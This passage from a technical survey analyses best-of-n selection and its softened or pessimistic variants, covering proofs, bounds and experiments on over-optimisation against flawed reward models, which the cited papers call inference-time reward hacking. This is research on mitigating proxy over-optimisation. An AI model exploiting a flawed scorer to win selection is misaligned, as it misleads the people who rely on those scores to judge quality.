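3. Return one candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ).

The temperature λ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and as λ grows, it becomes a uniformly random choice. (Some papers write exp(λr), so their λ is the inverse of this one.) The table applies the rule to the four rewards from the MBR-BoN example.

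| Candidate | Reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 97.6% | 51.9% | 31.5% |
| B | 1.6 | 1.8% | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| C | 1.5 | 0.7% | 19.1% | 24.5% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 18.2% |

If A is confident nonsense that the scorer overrates, best-of-n returns it every time, while soft best-of-n with λ = 0.5 returns it about half the time. But if A really is the best response, soft best-of-n still returns a different one about half the time.

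Adding five points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every score by ten changes them, because it has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. The soft rule therefore depends on the gaps between the scores as well as their order, whereas best-of-n depends only on the order.

### What the draw approximates

A response appears among the candidates in proportion to its probability under the reference model, and step 3 multiplies its chances by exp(r/λ). With many candidates, the output therefore approaches

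$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right]}.$$

This is the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with λ in place of β, and it requires no training. The rule only approximates this solution because step 3 divides by the average of exp(r/λ) over n candidates instead of over everything the model could write. Chi-squared and Tsallis penalties lead to other weights.

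With π_{n,λ} for the actual output distribution, Verdun and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{n,\lambda})\;\le\;\log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) divided by its mean, both taken over the reference model's output. The first inequality assumes independent samples and a finite number of possible responses, and the second also assumes that all scores lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed λ, the divergence from the target is therefore at most proportional to 1/n.

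It follows that λ ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε) is enough to bring the output within ε nats of the target. For ε = 0.1, that means a λ of about 0.5 with 16 candidates and 0.25 with 128. At λ = 0.1, the bound requires more than 50,000 candidates, so it is of little use for rules close to plain best-of-n.

Verdun and colleagues also argue that no better rate than 1/n is possible, but this appears to be a mistake. Suppose the model can write only two responses. The chance of returning the better one is the average of a smooth function of its share among the candidates. The variance of that share is proportional to 1/n, so the chance differs from its target by an amount proportional to 1/n. When this difference is small, the KL divergence is proportional to its square, so the divergence shrinks like 1/n². The upper bound remains valid, but in practice soft best-of-n needs fewer candidates than the bound suggests.

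### A random number of candidates

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which always returns the top scorer but makes n random. It draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and generates k + 1 candidates, so that there is always at least one to return.

Best-of-Poisson multiplies the reference probability of a response at place u in the score order by (1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)). This factor is close to the optimal one, which Gui and colleagues showed is proportional to e^(cu). At the same average place in the score order, Best-of-Poisson moves the output at most 0.007 nats further from the reference model than the optimal rule does.

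Plain best-of-n is nearly as good. The same calculation for fixed n gives an excess of about 0.02 nats at n = 2 or 3, and less for large n. The more practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any value, while n must be a whole number. However, the amount of selection varies between prompts. With μ = 7 there are eight candidates on average, but about 8% of prompts get four or fewer. Best-of-Poisson also still selects an overrated response whenever it is among the candidates.

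### Where stronger selection stops helping

In a theorem about over-optimisation, Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality, under any bounded measure, changes direction at most once as n or μ grows. Quality would then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking" and saw it in their experiments.

The theorem is too general. Suppose a response has quality 1 if its score lies between the median and the top 10%, or in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 otherwise. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

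$$0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.999^n,$$

which rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 around n = 45 and is back up to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Their proof applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that itself changes with n, which that theorem doesn't allow. The conclusion does hold if average quality changes direction at most once along the score order, as in the analysis by Gui, Shao and colleagues.

At a turning point, a small change in selection strength has no effect on expected quality. For best-of-n, with Q(u) for the average quality at place u, this means

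$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The condition for soft best-of-n is easier to interpret. A small decrease in λ moves probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring candidates, which helps only if the higher-scoring ones are better. Lowering λ stops helping when the covariance between score and true quality, under the current selection probabilities, averages zero over candidate sets.

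In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, a response's quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the fraction of responses that score lower. Quality therefore peaks at about the 92nd percentile of scores. If the best response has quality 1, a random response averages 0.19. Best-of-n averages at most 0.68, with 12 or 13 candidates, and only 0.32 with 80.

#### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the turning point:

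1. Collect a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true-quality score.
2. Replace each proxy score by its place in the score order, between 0 and 1.
3. Use the sample to estimate how expected true quality changes with n, μ or 1/λ.
4. Search numerically for the setting at which that change is zero.

The algorithm doesn't need the language model's probabilities, and it needs to run only once for each combination of model and scorer. The true-quality scores can come from people, a judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. They need to cover enough of the responses that are likely to win. At n = 100, most winners come from about the top 1% of the scorer's scores, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled responses contains only about ten of those.

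A team could also use the same labels to estimate expected quality directly at every n, so HedgeTune saves some computation but no labelling. HedgeTune is less dependable for tuning λ, because the theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n and Khalaf and colleagues ran into numerical instability with it.

They tested tuned selection in two experiments. The first used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. A reward model's scores served as true quality, and the proxy copied them except among the highest scores, where it reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from n of about 50 onwards. (The true reward here was the chance that the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%.)

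In the second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. They then used the proxies to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. With some proxies, any amount of selection lowered the gold score, so it was best to choose a response at random.

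Soft selection reached the same peak quality as plain best-of-n. A team that knows the best n can therefore get that quality from plain best-of-n with fewer candidates. Soft selection is more useful when n is already fixed at a large value, for example because the same candidates serve another purpose.

Softening can work less well than using fewer candidates. Suppose the earlier scorer, which gives its top score to one bad response in a hundred, has a top score of 4. With many candidates and λ = 2, the soft rule returns the bad response about 6% of the time, and expected quality is 0.16. No other λ does much better. Best-of-128 is far worse, at −2.9, but best-of-8 achieves 0.93. The soft rule falls short of best-of-8 because λ must be so large to keep the bad response rare that the draw barely favours good responses over average ones.

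### Exponential noise

Soft best-of-n is equivalent to dividing each score by λ, adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each, and returning the candidate with the highest total. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) replaces the Gumbel noise with exponential noise of mean 1. For the four candidates above at λ = 0.5, this changes the probabilities from 52, 23, 19 and 6% to about 62, 19, 15 and 4%, so the new rule favours the top scorer more at the same λ.

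With more candidates it also approaches the target π_λ faster. Let r_max be the highest score any response can get, and draw a line at r_max/λ. A candidate with score r crosses the line if its noise exceeds (r_max − r)/λ, which happens with probability e^((r − r_max)/λ). That probability is proportional to exp(r/λ), so a candidate that crosses is an exact draw from π_λ. If several cross, the distance by which each one does so is independent of its score, so returning the highest total introduces no bias. With ρ for the chance that a random candidate fails to cross, the output distribution is

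$$(1-\rho^n)\,\pi_\lambda+\rho^n\,q_n,$$

where q_n is the distribution of the output when no candidate crosses. The error shrinks by a constant factor with every added candidate.

Liu and colleagues calculated the difference for a model with three possible responses. With ten candidates and λ = 0.5, the divergence from the target was 0.0062 nats for soft best-of-n and 0.0004 for ExpBoN. (The bound of Verdun and colleagues gives 0.045 for the soft rule.)

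The advantage may be much smaller for long responses, because ρ is close to 1 when top scores are rare. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, r_max is 5 above the mean and λ is 0.5, only about one candidate in 3,000 crosses the threshold. With 16 candidates, nearly all the output then comes from q_n, which the formula barely describes. Liu and colleagues also warn that reaching the target faster can make over-optimisation worse if the score that defines the target is wrong.

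ExpBoN can speed up guided speculative inference, in which a small model drafts candidates for each step of a solution and a larger model helps to score them. Because a candidate that crosses the threshold is already an exact draw, the system can often stop before the larger model has processed the remaining candidates. On three mathematics and science benchmarks with 16 candidates, this reduced estimated computation by 39% with Qwen 2.5 models and 45% with Qwen 3. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

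With Qwen 3, however, the simpler method of running soft best-of-n on the larger model alone was more accurate (65.9% against 61.8%) and used about a fifth less computation, but it was slower (1.34 seconds per step against 1.05).

### Limits on drift and on lost quality

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n never moves the output further from the reference model than the target π_λ does, whatever n is. They also give an upper bound that a team can estimate from the selection probabilities w_i alone. It is the average, over many sets of candidates, of

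$$\log n+\sum_i w_i\log w_i.$$

For the four candidates at λ = 0.5, this quantity is 0.23 nats, compared with a limit of 0.64 for best-of-4. The average never exceeds the target's divergence by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a numerical search suggests the true maximum excess is nearer 0.15. The target's divergence has to be finite, but the scores don't have to be bounded.

An earlier bound by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, depends only on n, λ and the range R of the scores:

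$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{n,\lambda}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}}.$$

If all possible scores lay between 0.9 and 2.0, this would give 1.10 nats for the same example, more than best-of-4 itself can cause.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is how far the average true reward falls short of the best possible. For true and proxy rewards between 0 and R, it is at most

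$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{true}}}\right)+2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\left(1+\tfrac{C_{\text{proxy}}-1}{n}\right)}+\lambda\log C_{\text{true}}.$$

C_proxy is one divided by the probability that the reference model generates a response with the highest possible proxy score, and C_true is the same for the true reward. ε_λ is an average of the proxy's squared errors that gives extra weight to large ones. As λ approaches zero, ε_λ approaches the largest squared error.

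The first term is the loss from the proxy's errors, the second is the loss from having only n candidates, and the third is the loss from not always taking the top scorer. Softening the selection lowers the first term and raises the third. This can be worthwhile if the proxy's largest errors are rare, because the first term depends on the largest error under best-of-n but on something closer to a typical error under soft selection.

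The bound is too loose to help choose λ. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, each square root of C is 1,000. With typical errors of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first term is about 20, although the regret can't exceed 1. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the regret is smaller.

Aminian and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model answer prompts from a dataset of safety attacks, and GPT-4o graded how harmless the selected answers were. When the weaker of two reward models scored the answers, best-of-n selected more harmful ones at large n, and soft selection reduced this effect.

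### A test in robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on simulated robots, where they could measure the outcome directly. A model proposed 75 short sequences of actions, a simulator predicted where each would lead, and a formula scored the predictions for safety and progress. They built errors into this simulator but not into the simulated world where the robot acted. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task safely, followed by the percentage with a safety violation.

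| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best of four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 / 7.8 | 53.0 / 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 7.2 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5 / 9.8 | 45.8 / 8.2 |

Without selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. The gains from softening are modest, and each figure comes from only 600 attempts, so chance could produce a difference of four points. Picking the best of four settings after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection.

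Best-of-75 safely completed 49.8% of tasks with an error-free scoring simulator, fewer than soft selection did with either arm error. Some of soft selection's gain may therefore be unrelated to simulator errors. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even an error-free simulator gives a proxy for completing the task.

Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights of safety and progress in the score. This helped with the arm that responded too strongly, but safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the arm that responded too weakly.

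### Setting λ for a different scorer

Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson, ExpBoN and the divergence estimate of Phan and colleagues need only samples and their scores, so a confidence measure, a likelihood ratio, a small classifier or a judge's probability of "yes" can replace the reward model. HedgeTune also needs true-quality labels. MBR decoding, which scores candidates against one another, fits the theory less well. A knockout tournament gives a winner but no scores for the formula.

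A value of λ that suits one scorer can be useless for another. In the robot study, the typical spread of scores within a set of candidates was 0.110 with noisy object positions and 0.023 with the arm that responded too strongly. At λ = 0.01, a candidate that scored one typical spread above another would be about 60,000 times as likely to be drawn in the first case and ten times as likely in the second.

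The scorers for text differ even more. At λ = 0.5, a lead of 0.05 in an SHP-Large score raises a candidate's odds by only about 10%, so the draw is nearly random. A lead of five nats in a log-likelihood ratio multiplies the odds by 22,000, so the draw is almost the same as best-of-n.

Khattar and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing the scores by their typical spread, which they measured once for each kind of error and then kept fixed. Dividing by the spread within each set of candidates would be riskier, because trivial differences between equally good candidates would count as much as large ones. HedgeTune replaces each score with its rank, which also removes the units but requires enough scored responses to know the ranking.

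λ = 1 has a natural meaning for two kinds of scorer. With a Bradley-Terry reward model and two candidates, the soft rule returns each candidate with the predicted probability that annotators would prefer it. If the scorer is the log-likelihood ratio of a tuned model to an untuned one, and the untuned model generates the candidates, the target π_λ at λ = 1 is the tuned model's distribution. A smaller λ moves the target further from the untuned model than the tuning did, in the same direction.

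## Pessimistic selection, and whether plain best-of-n needs it

Pessimism is the principle, taken from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, of acting on a cautious estimate of a value when the data leaves that value uncertain. In best-of-n, this means trusting a high score less if it could easily be an error. Soft best-of-n and its relatives make selection less greedy, but they are not designed around uncertainty in the scores. Several selection rules published since 2025 apply pessimism, and researchers disagree about whether plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n needs any of them.

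### Coverage and regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a selection rule can guarantee if one knows only the average error of the proxy. Both the proxy reward r̂ and the true reward r* lie between 0 and R_max, and the error ε is defined by

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big].$$

This average covers the reference model's ordinary output, so the proxy can still be far off on responses that the model rarely writes.

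The regret is the amount by which the selected responses' average true reward falls short of that of some better distribution π*. How hard π* is to match depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose π* is the reference model restricted to its good responses, which make up 5% of its output. Each good response is then 20 times as likely under π* as under the reference model, so C is 20. A small C means the reference model is likely to produce good responses.

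Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(Cε²). For best-of-n with a large enough n, they show that the regret is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon^2)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the loss from failing to draw a good response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term grows with n because the proxy's average error can be small even when its errors on rare responses are large. If the proxy is wrong only on a share 1/n of the reference model's output, its error there can be as large as ε√n. With ε = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, and n = 100, the proxy could give a perfect score to worthless responses that make up 1% of the output. Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such response.

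With the n that best balances the two terms, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithm, while the lower limit for all rules is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every n there is a case, possibly a different one for each n, in which best-of-n loses about ε^(2/3). So knowing C and ε isn't enough to choose a good n, but testing on the task itself might still find one.

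Best-of-n has a better guarantee when the largest value of π*/π_ref is small, not just its average, C. A well-chosen n then comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit, with the largest ratio in place of C. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition when right answers are reasonably common, because π* can make every right answer more likely by the same factor. When quality is graded, the largest ratio can be much larger than C. For example, if π* doubles the probability of most good responses but makes a few superb ones a thousand times as likely, C may be about 3 while the largest ratio is 1,000.

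### The chi-squared rule

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose chooses the distribution π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-1\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence contains the coverage coefficient of π itself, so it directly penalises making rare responses much more common. The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β), where the cut-off τ makes the probabilities sum to one. To sample from it approximately:

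1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the τ at which the weights max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β) average 1 over the candidates.
3. Go through a second batch of n responses in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R_max − τ)/β.
4. Return the first response accepted, or one more random sample if none is.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same batch for both stages and returned the highest-scoring candidate if the procedure accepted none. The table gives each candidate's share of the total weight for the four rewards used earlier.

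| Candidate | Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100% | 63% | 37.5% |
| B | 1.6 | 0% | 23% | 27.5% |
| C | 1.5 | 0% | 13% | 25% |
| D | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A small β gives best-of-n. Above the cut-off, the weights rise linearly with the score, whereas in soft best-of-n they rise exponentially. Since τ can't be lower than −β, no weight exceeds R_max/β + 1, so the target distribution multiplies a response's probability by at most that much, however large n is. In best-of-n the corresponding limit is n. Best-of-n therefore uses n to set both how widely to search and how far to trust the scores, while the chi-squared rule uses β to set how far to trust the scores and leaves n to set the search.

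Once n is somewhat larger than R_max/β, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal. The resulting bound matches, up to a constant, the lower limit for all rules, so the rule is optimal in that sense. Because n doesn't appear in the bound, more samples never weaken the guarantee, but actual quality can still fall as n grows if it started above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on C and ε, which a team usually doesn't know.

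#### Results with four reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, on 512 competition problems from MATH, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They compared the chi-squared rule at its best β with best-of-n at n = 8,192. Each cell shows the percentage by which the chi-squared rule, and then best-of-n, changed accuracy relative to a single sample. (The OASST model here has 1.4 billion parameters and is not the small encoder in the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed.)

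| Generator and task | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 10.3 / −20.1 | 46.2 / 47.5 | 129.6 / 133.1 | 91.4 / 102.1 |

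The chi-squared rule beat best-of-n in 28 of the 44 combinations of generator, task and reward model, lost in 15 and tied in one. Many of the differences are within the noise. The rule's clearest gains came with OASST, the weakest reward model, where best-of-n often did worse than no selection.

The comparison gives the chi-squared rule an advantage, because β was tuned while n was fixed at a value far larger than most people would use. When Huang and colleagues also tuned n, the two methods performed similarly. They expected this for tasks with only right and wrong answers, where their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal. Their one open-ended test, on 128 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

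### Best-of-n judged by win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. It replaces expected reward with the win rate against a fresh sample from the reference model, where the true reward decides which response wins. Regret is then the gap between the win rates of π* and the selection rule.

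They also measure the proxy's error differently, as the share ε_pw of response pairs it ranks wrongly. (A pair counts as half an error if the proxy or the true reward ties it, but not both.) This suits best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every proxy score would change the squared error but not ε_pw.

For coverage, they use the E_M-divergence

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\max\big(0,\ \pi^*(y\mid x)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

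Selection can make any response at most M times as likely as it is under the reference model, and the divergence is the share of π*'s probability that this limit cuts off. If good responses make up 5% of the reference model's output and all of π*'s output, a limit of M = 20 cuts off nothing and a limit of M = 10 cuts off half.

Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

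$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\,L+\mathcal{E}_{n/L}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad L=\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}).$$

They also prove that every selection rule has cases where its regret is at least a constant times the minimum of Mε_pw + E_M over M. Best-of-n with the right n therefore comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee, but it still over-optimises when n is too large because the first term keeps growing.

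#### A random pick from the top scores

To remove that decline, Sriraman and Block maximise the expected proxy reward minus R_max times the E_M-divergence. Moving probability to a response beyond M times its original level costs R_max per unit and can't gain more than R_max, so it is never worth doing. The best use of the remaining freedom is to make the highest-scoring responses exactly M times as likely, until they account for all the probability. The solution is therefore the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of its scores. In practice:

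1. Draw n candidates and rank them by score.
2. Keep the top n/M, rounded up.
3. Return one of these at random.

When n is at most M, this rule is the same as best-of-n. When n is larger, the rule locates the top 1/M more precisely but doesn't select any harder. The regret is at most a constant times E_M + Mε_pw + 1/n, and this bound never rises with n.

The scorer described earlier, which gives its top score to one terrible response in a hundred and rates the rest perfectly, shows the effect.

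| Rule | Expected quality | Win rate against a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.93 | 82% |
| Best-of-128 | −2.9 | 28% |
| Random pick from the top 16 of 128 (M = 8) | 1.1 | 86% |

Best-of-8 and the random pick each return the terrible response roughly 8% of the time. The random pick does better because its other choices all come from near the top, whereas eight samples sometimes include nothing very good. It needs sixteen times as many samples for this modest gain.

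The rule needs only a ranking, so it doesn't depend on the scorer's units, which make λ and β hard to carry over from one scorer to another. It works equally well with a likelihood ratio, a small classifier or the Borda scores from a judge's comparisons. But M still has to be tuned, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the rule performs with real reward models.

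They also prove that the chi-squared rule can have a win-rate regret many times that of the new rule, even when each uses its best setting. This is probably because the chi-squared rule's weights depend on the sizes of the scores, which ε_pw doesn't constrain.

#### Why the two papers disagree

The theorems are compatible because they concern different measures of success and different kinds of error. The lower bound for best-of-n in the paper by Huang and colleagues relies on a few rare responses whose rewards strongly affect the average. Such responses hardly affect a win rate, which counts narrow and large losses equally.

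If the terrible response in the example above had a quality of −50 instead of −5, all three win rates would stay the same, but the expected quality of best-of-8 would fall from 0.93 to about −2.5. Likewise, a response ten times as valuable as the runner-up wins no more comparisons than one that is slightly better.

Which analysis applies therefore depends on how the model is used. For everyday chat, where people mostly choose between acceptable answers, the win rate seems a reasonable goal, and there is little reason to use a complicated rule. For medical advice, or an agent that can delete files, the size of a mistake matters, so expected reward is the better measure. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent up to a constant factor, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

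Sriraman and Block extend their result to win rates against a different opponent, such as GPT-4 in AlpacaEval. The guarantee then worsens in proportion to the largest ratio between a response's probability under the opponent and its probability under the reference model. This ratio is probably enormous for long responses from two different models, so the extension offers little reassurance about such benchmarks.

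### Best-of-Tails

If neither greedy nor cautious selection is always right, a rule could choose between them for each prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do this by looking at how the highest scores are spread. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sort them from the highest, r₍₁₎, downwards. They then apply the Hill estimator, a standard tool in the statistics of extremes, to the top K:

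$$\hat\kappa=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}.$$

Hsu and colleagues set K to about √n. Suppose the top five scores among 16 candidates are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Their distances from the maximum possible score of 1 range from 0.02 to 0.20, and κ̂ is 1.17. If the top five are instead 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the distances are nearly equal and κ̂ is only 0.05. They call a large κ̂ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. The term usually refers to rare but extreme values.

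The estimate then sets the order α of a Tsallis divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence (as α approaches 1) and, up to a constant factor, the chi-squared divergence (α = 2):

$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},\qquad w(y)=\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

The method draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to w. With κ₀ = 0.1, the two prompts above get α = 1.92 and α = 1.33. Near α = 1 the weights are those of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 they rise linearly.

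The reasoning is that high scores are worth pursuing when they are rare, but when many candidates score near the maximum, the proxy's errors are more likely to determine which one is selected. Hsu and colleagues support this with upper bounds on regret in two limits, where nearly all scores are close to 0 or nearly all are close to 1. In both limits the candidates score almost alike and the rules barely differ, so the bounds indicate which way to adjust α but not how much it matters.

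A more basic difficulty is that κ̂ depends only on the proxy's scores, so it can fail to distinguish an easy prompt with many excellent answers from one on which the proxy overrates many bad answers. Another measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance in the tests of tail calibration, which is a reason to doubt κ̂.

#### Experiments with Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues used three generators (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 3B and Mistral 7B), with n up to 1,024, and the same four reward models and three kinds of question as Huang and colleagues. They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, using a reward model trained on human preferences to provide the gold score.

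In many settings, the curves for best-of-n and soft best-of-n peaked and then declined, while the curve for the chi-squared baseline levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally peaked higher than that baseline and avoided most of the decline. However, it only matched best-of-n with Llama 3 3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, and only matched the chi-squared baseline with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

That baseline may also be weaker than the original rule. Hsu and colleagues' printed formula for it makes the weight proportional to the score and omits the cut-off τ. A response scoring 0.9 would then be at most three times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.3, whereas the original rule can put all the weight on the top scorer. If the experiments used the printed formula, the missing cut-off caused some of the excessive caution that Hsu and colleagues found.

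The Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, and most values of n that people use in practice are below that.

### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared rule and the random pick from the top scores limit how much selection can favour any response, whether or not that response is unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of responses on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. It reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a bonus for visiting states that a small network predicts badly, because bad predictions are a sign of novelty.

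The method takes the hidden state T(x,y) that the reward model computes at one of its layers, and trains a second, lightweight network P to predict it. The training data are the reference model's own responses to a set of prompts, so the method needs prompts but no labels. On familiar kinds of response the prediction is accurate, and on unfamiliar ones it tends to be poor. Selection then uses

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

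after bringing both terms to a common scale. The reward model stays frozen throughout.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the generator and OpenAssistant's reward model as the scorer. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n up to 512, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
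|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, best-of-n with the penalty scores 3.3 points higher than the best-tuned plain best-of-n. The penalty also removes most of the decline in accuracy, leaving a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two tasks, using the reward model's score makes results worse, and picking the most familiar response works best.

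Part of the effect may come from formatting. BigBench-Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score far above 1.7%, so the reward model probably selected many responses without a readable answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranks a long, wrong solution that doesn't follow the required answer format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moves it to 996th. The penalty favours familiar responses, which end in the expected way. That is useful, but it is different from detecting false reasoning.

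Accuracy depends on the predictor's target. When the predictor learned the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the hidden states more closely but selected worse responses, with accuracy peaking at about 80% compared with about 82% for the lightweight ones. This was apparently because the larger predictors also predicted the hidden states of unfamiliar responses well.

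The paper dismisses MBR-BoN as impractical because comparing all candidates takes time proportional to n², but with cosine similarity it is enough to compare each candidate once with the average embedding. MBR-BoN also works with any scorer, while the new penalty needs access to a reward model's hidden states. If the scorer is a small classifier on the generator's hidden states, the penalty could perhaps use those states as its target instead, but the paper doesn't test this.

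### Rare excellent responses

Hsu and colleagues and *From Curiosity to Caution* both object that the chi-squared rule, a form of pessimistic selection, discards the best responses along with the bad ones.

The loss from rules that limit selection is easy to calculate. Suppose an outstanding response appears once in a thousand samples and the scorer ranks it first. Best-of-1000 returns one 63% of the time. A rule that never makes a response more than eight times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling returns one at most 0.8% of the time. Whether this matters again depends on the measure of success. With a perfect scorer, a random pick from the top eighth still wins about 94% of comparisons with a fresh sample, so the limit lowers the win rate by at most about six points. But if the outstanding response is the only correct proof, the limit lowers the success rate from 63% to at most 0.8%.

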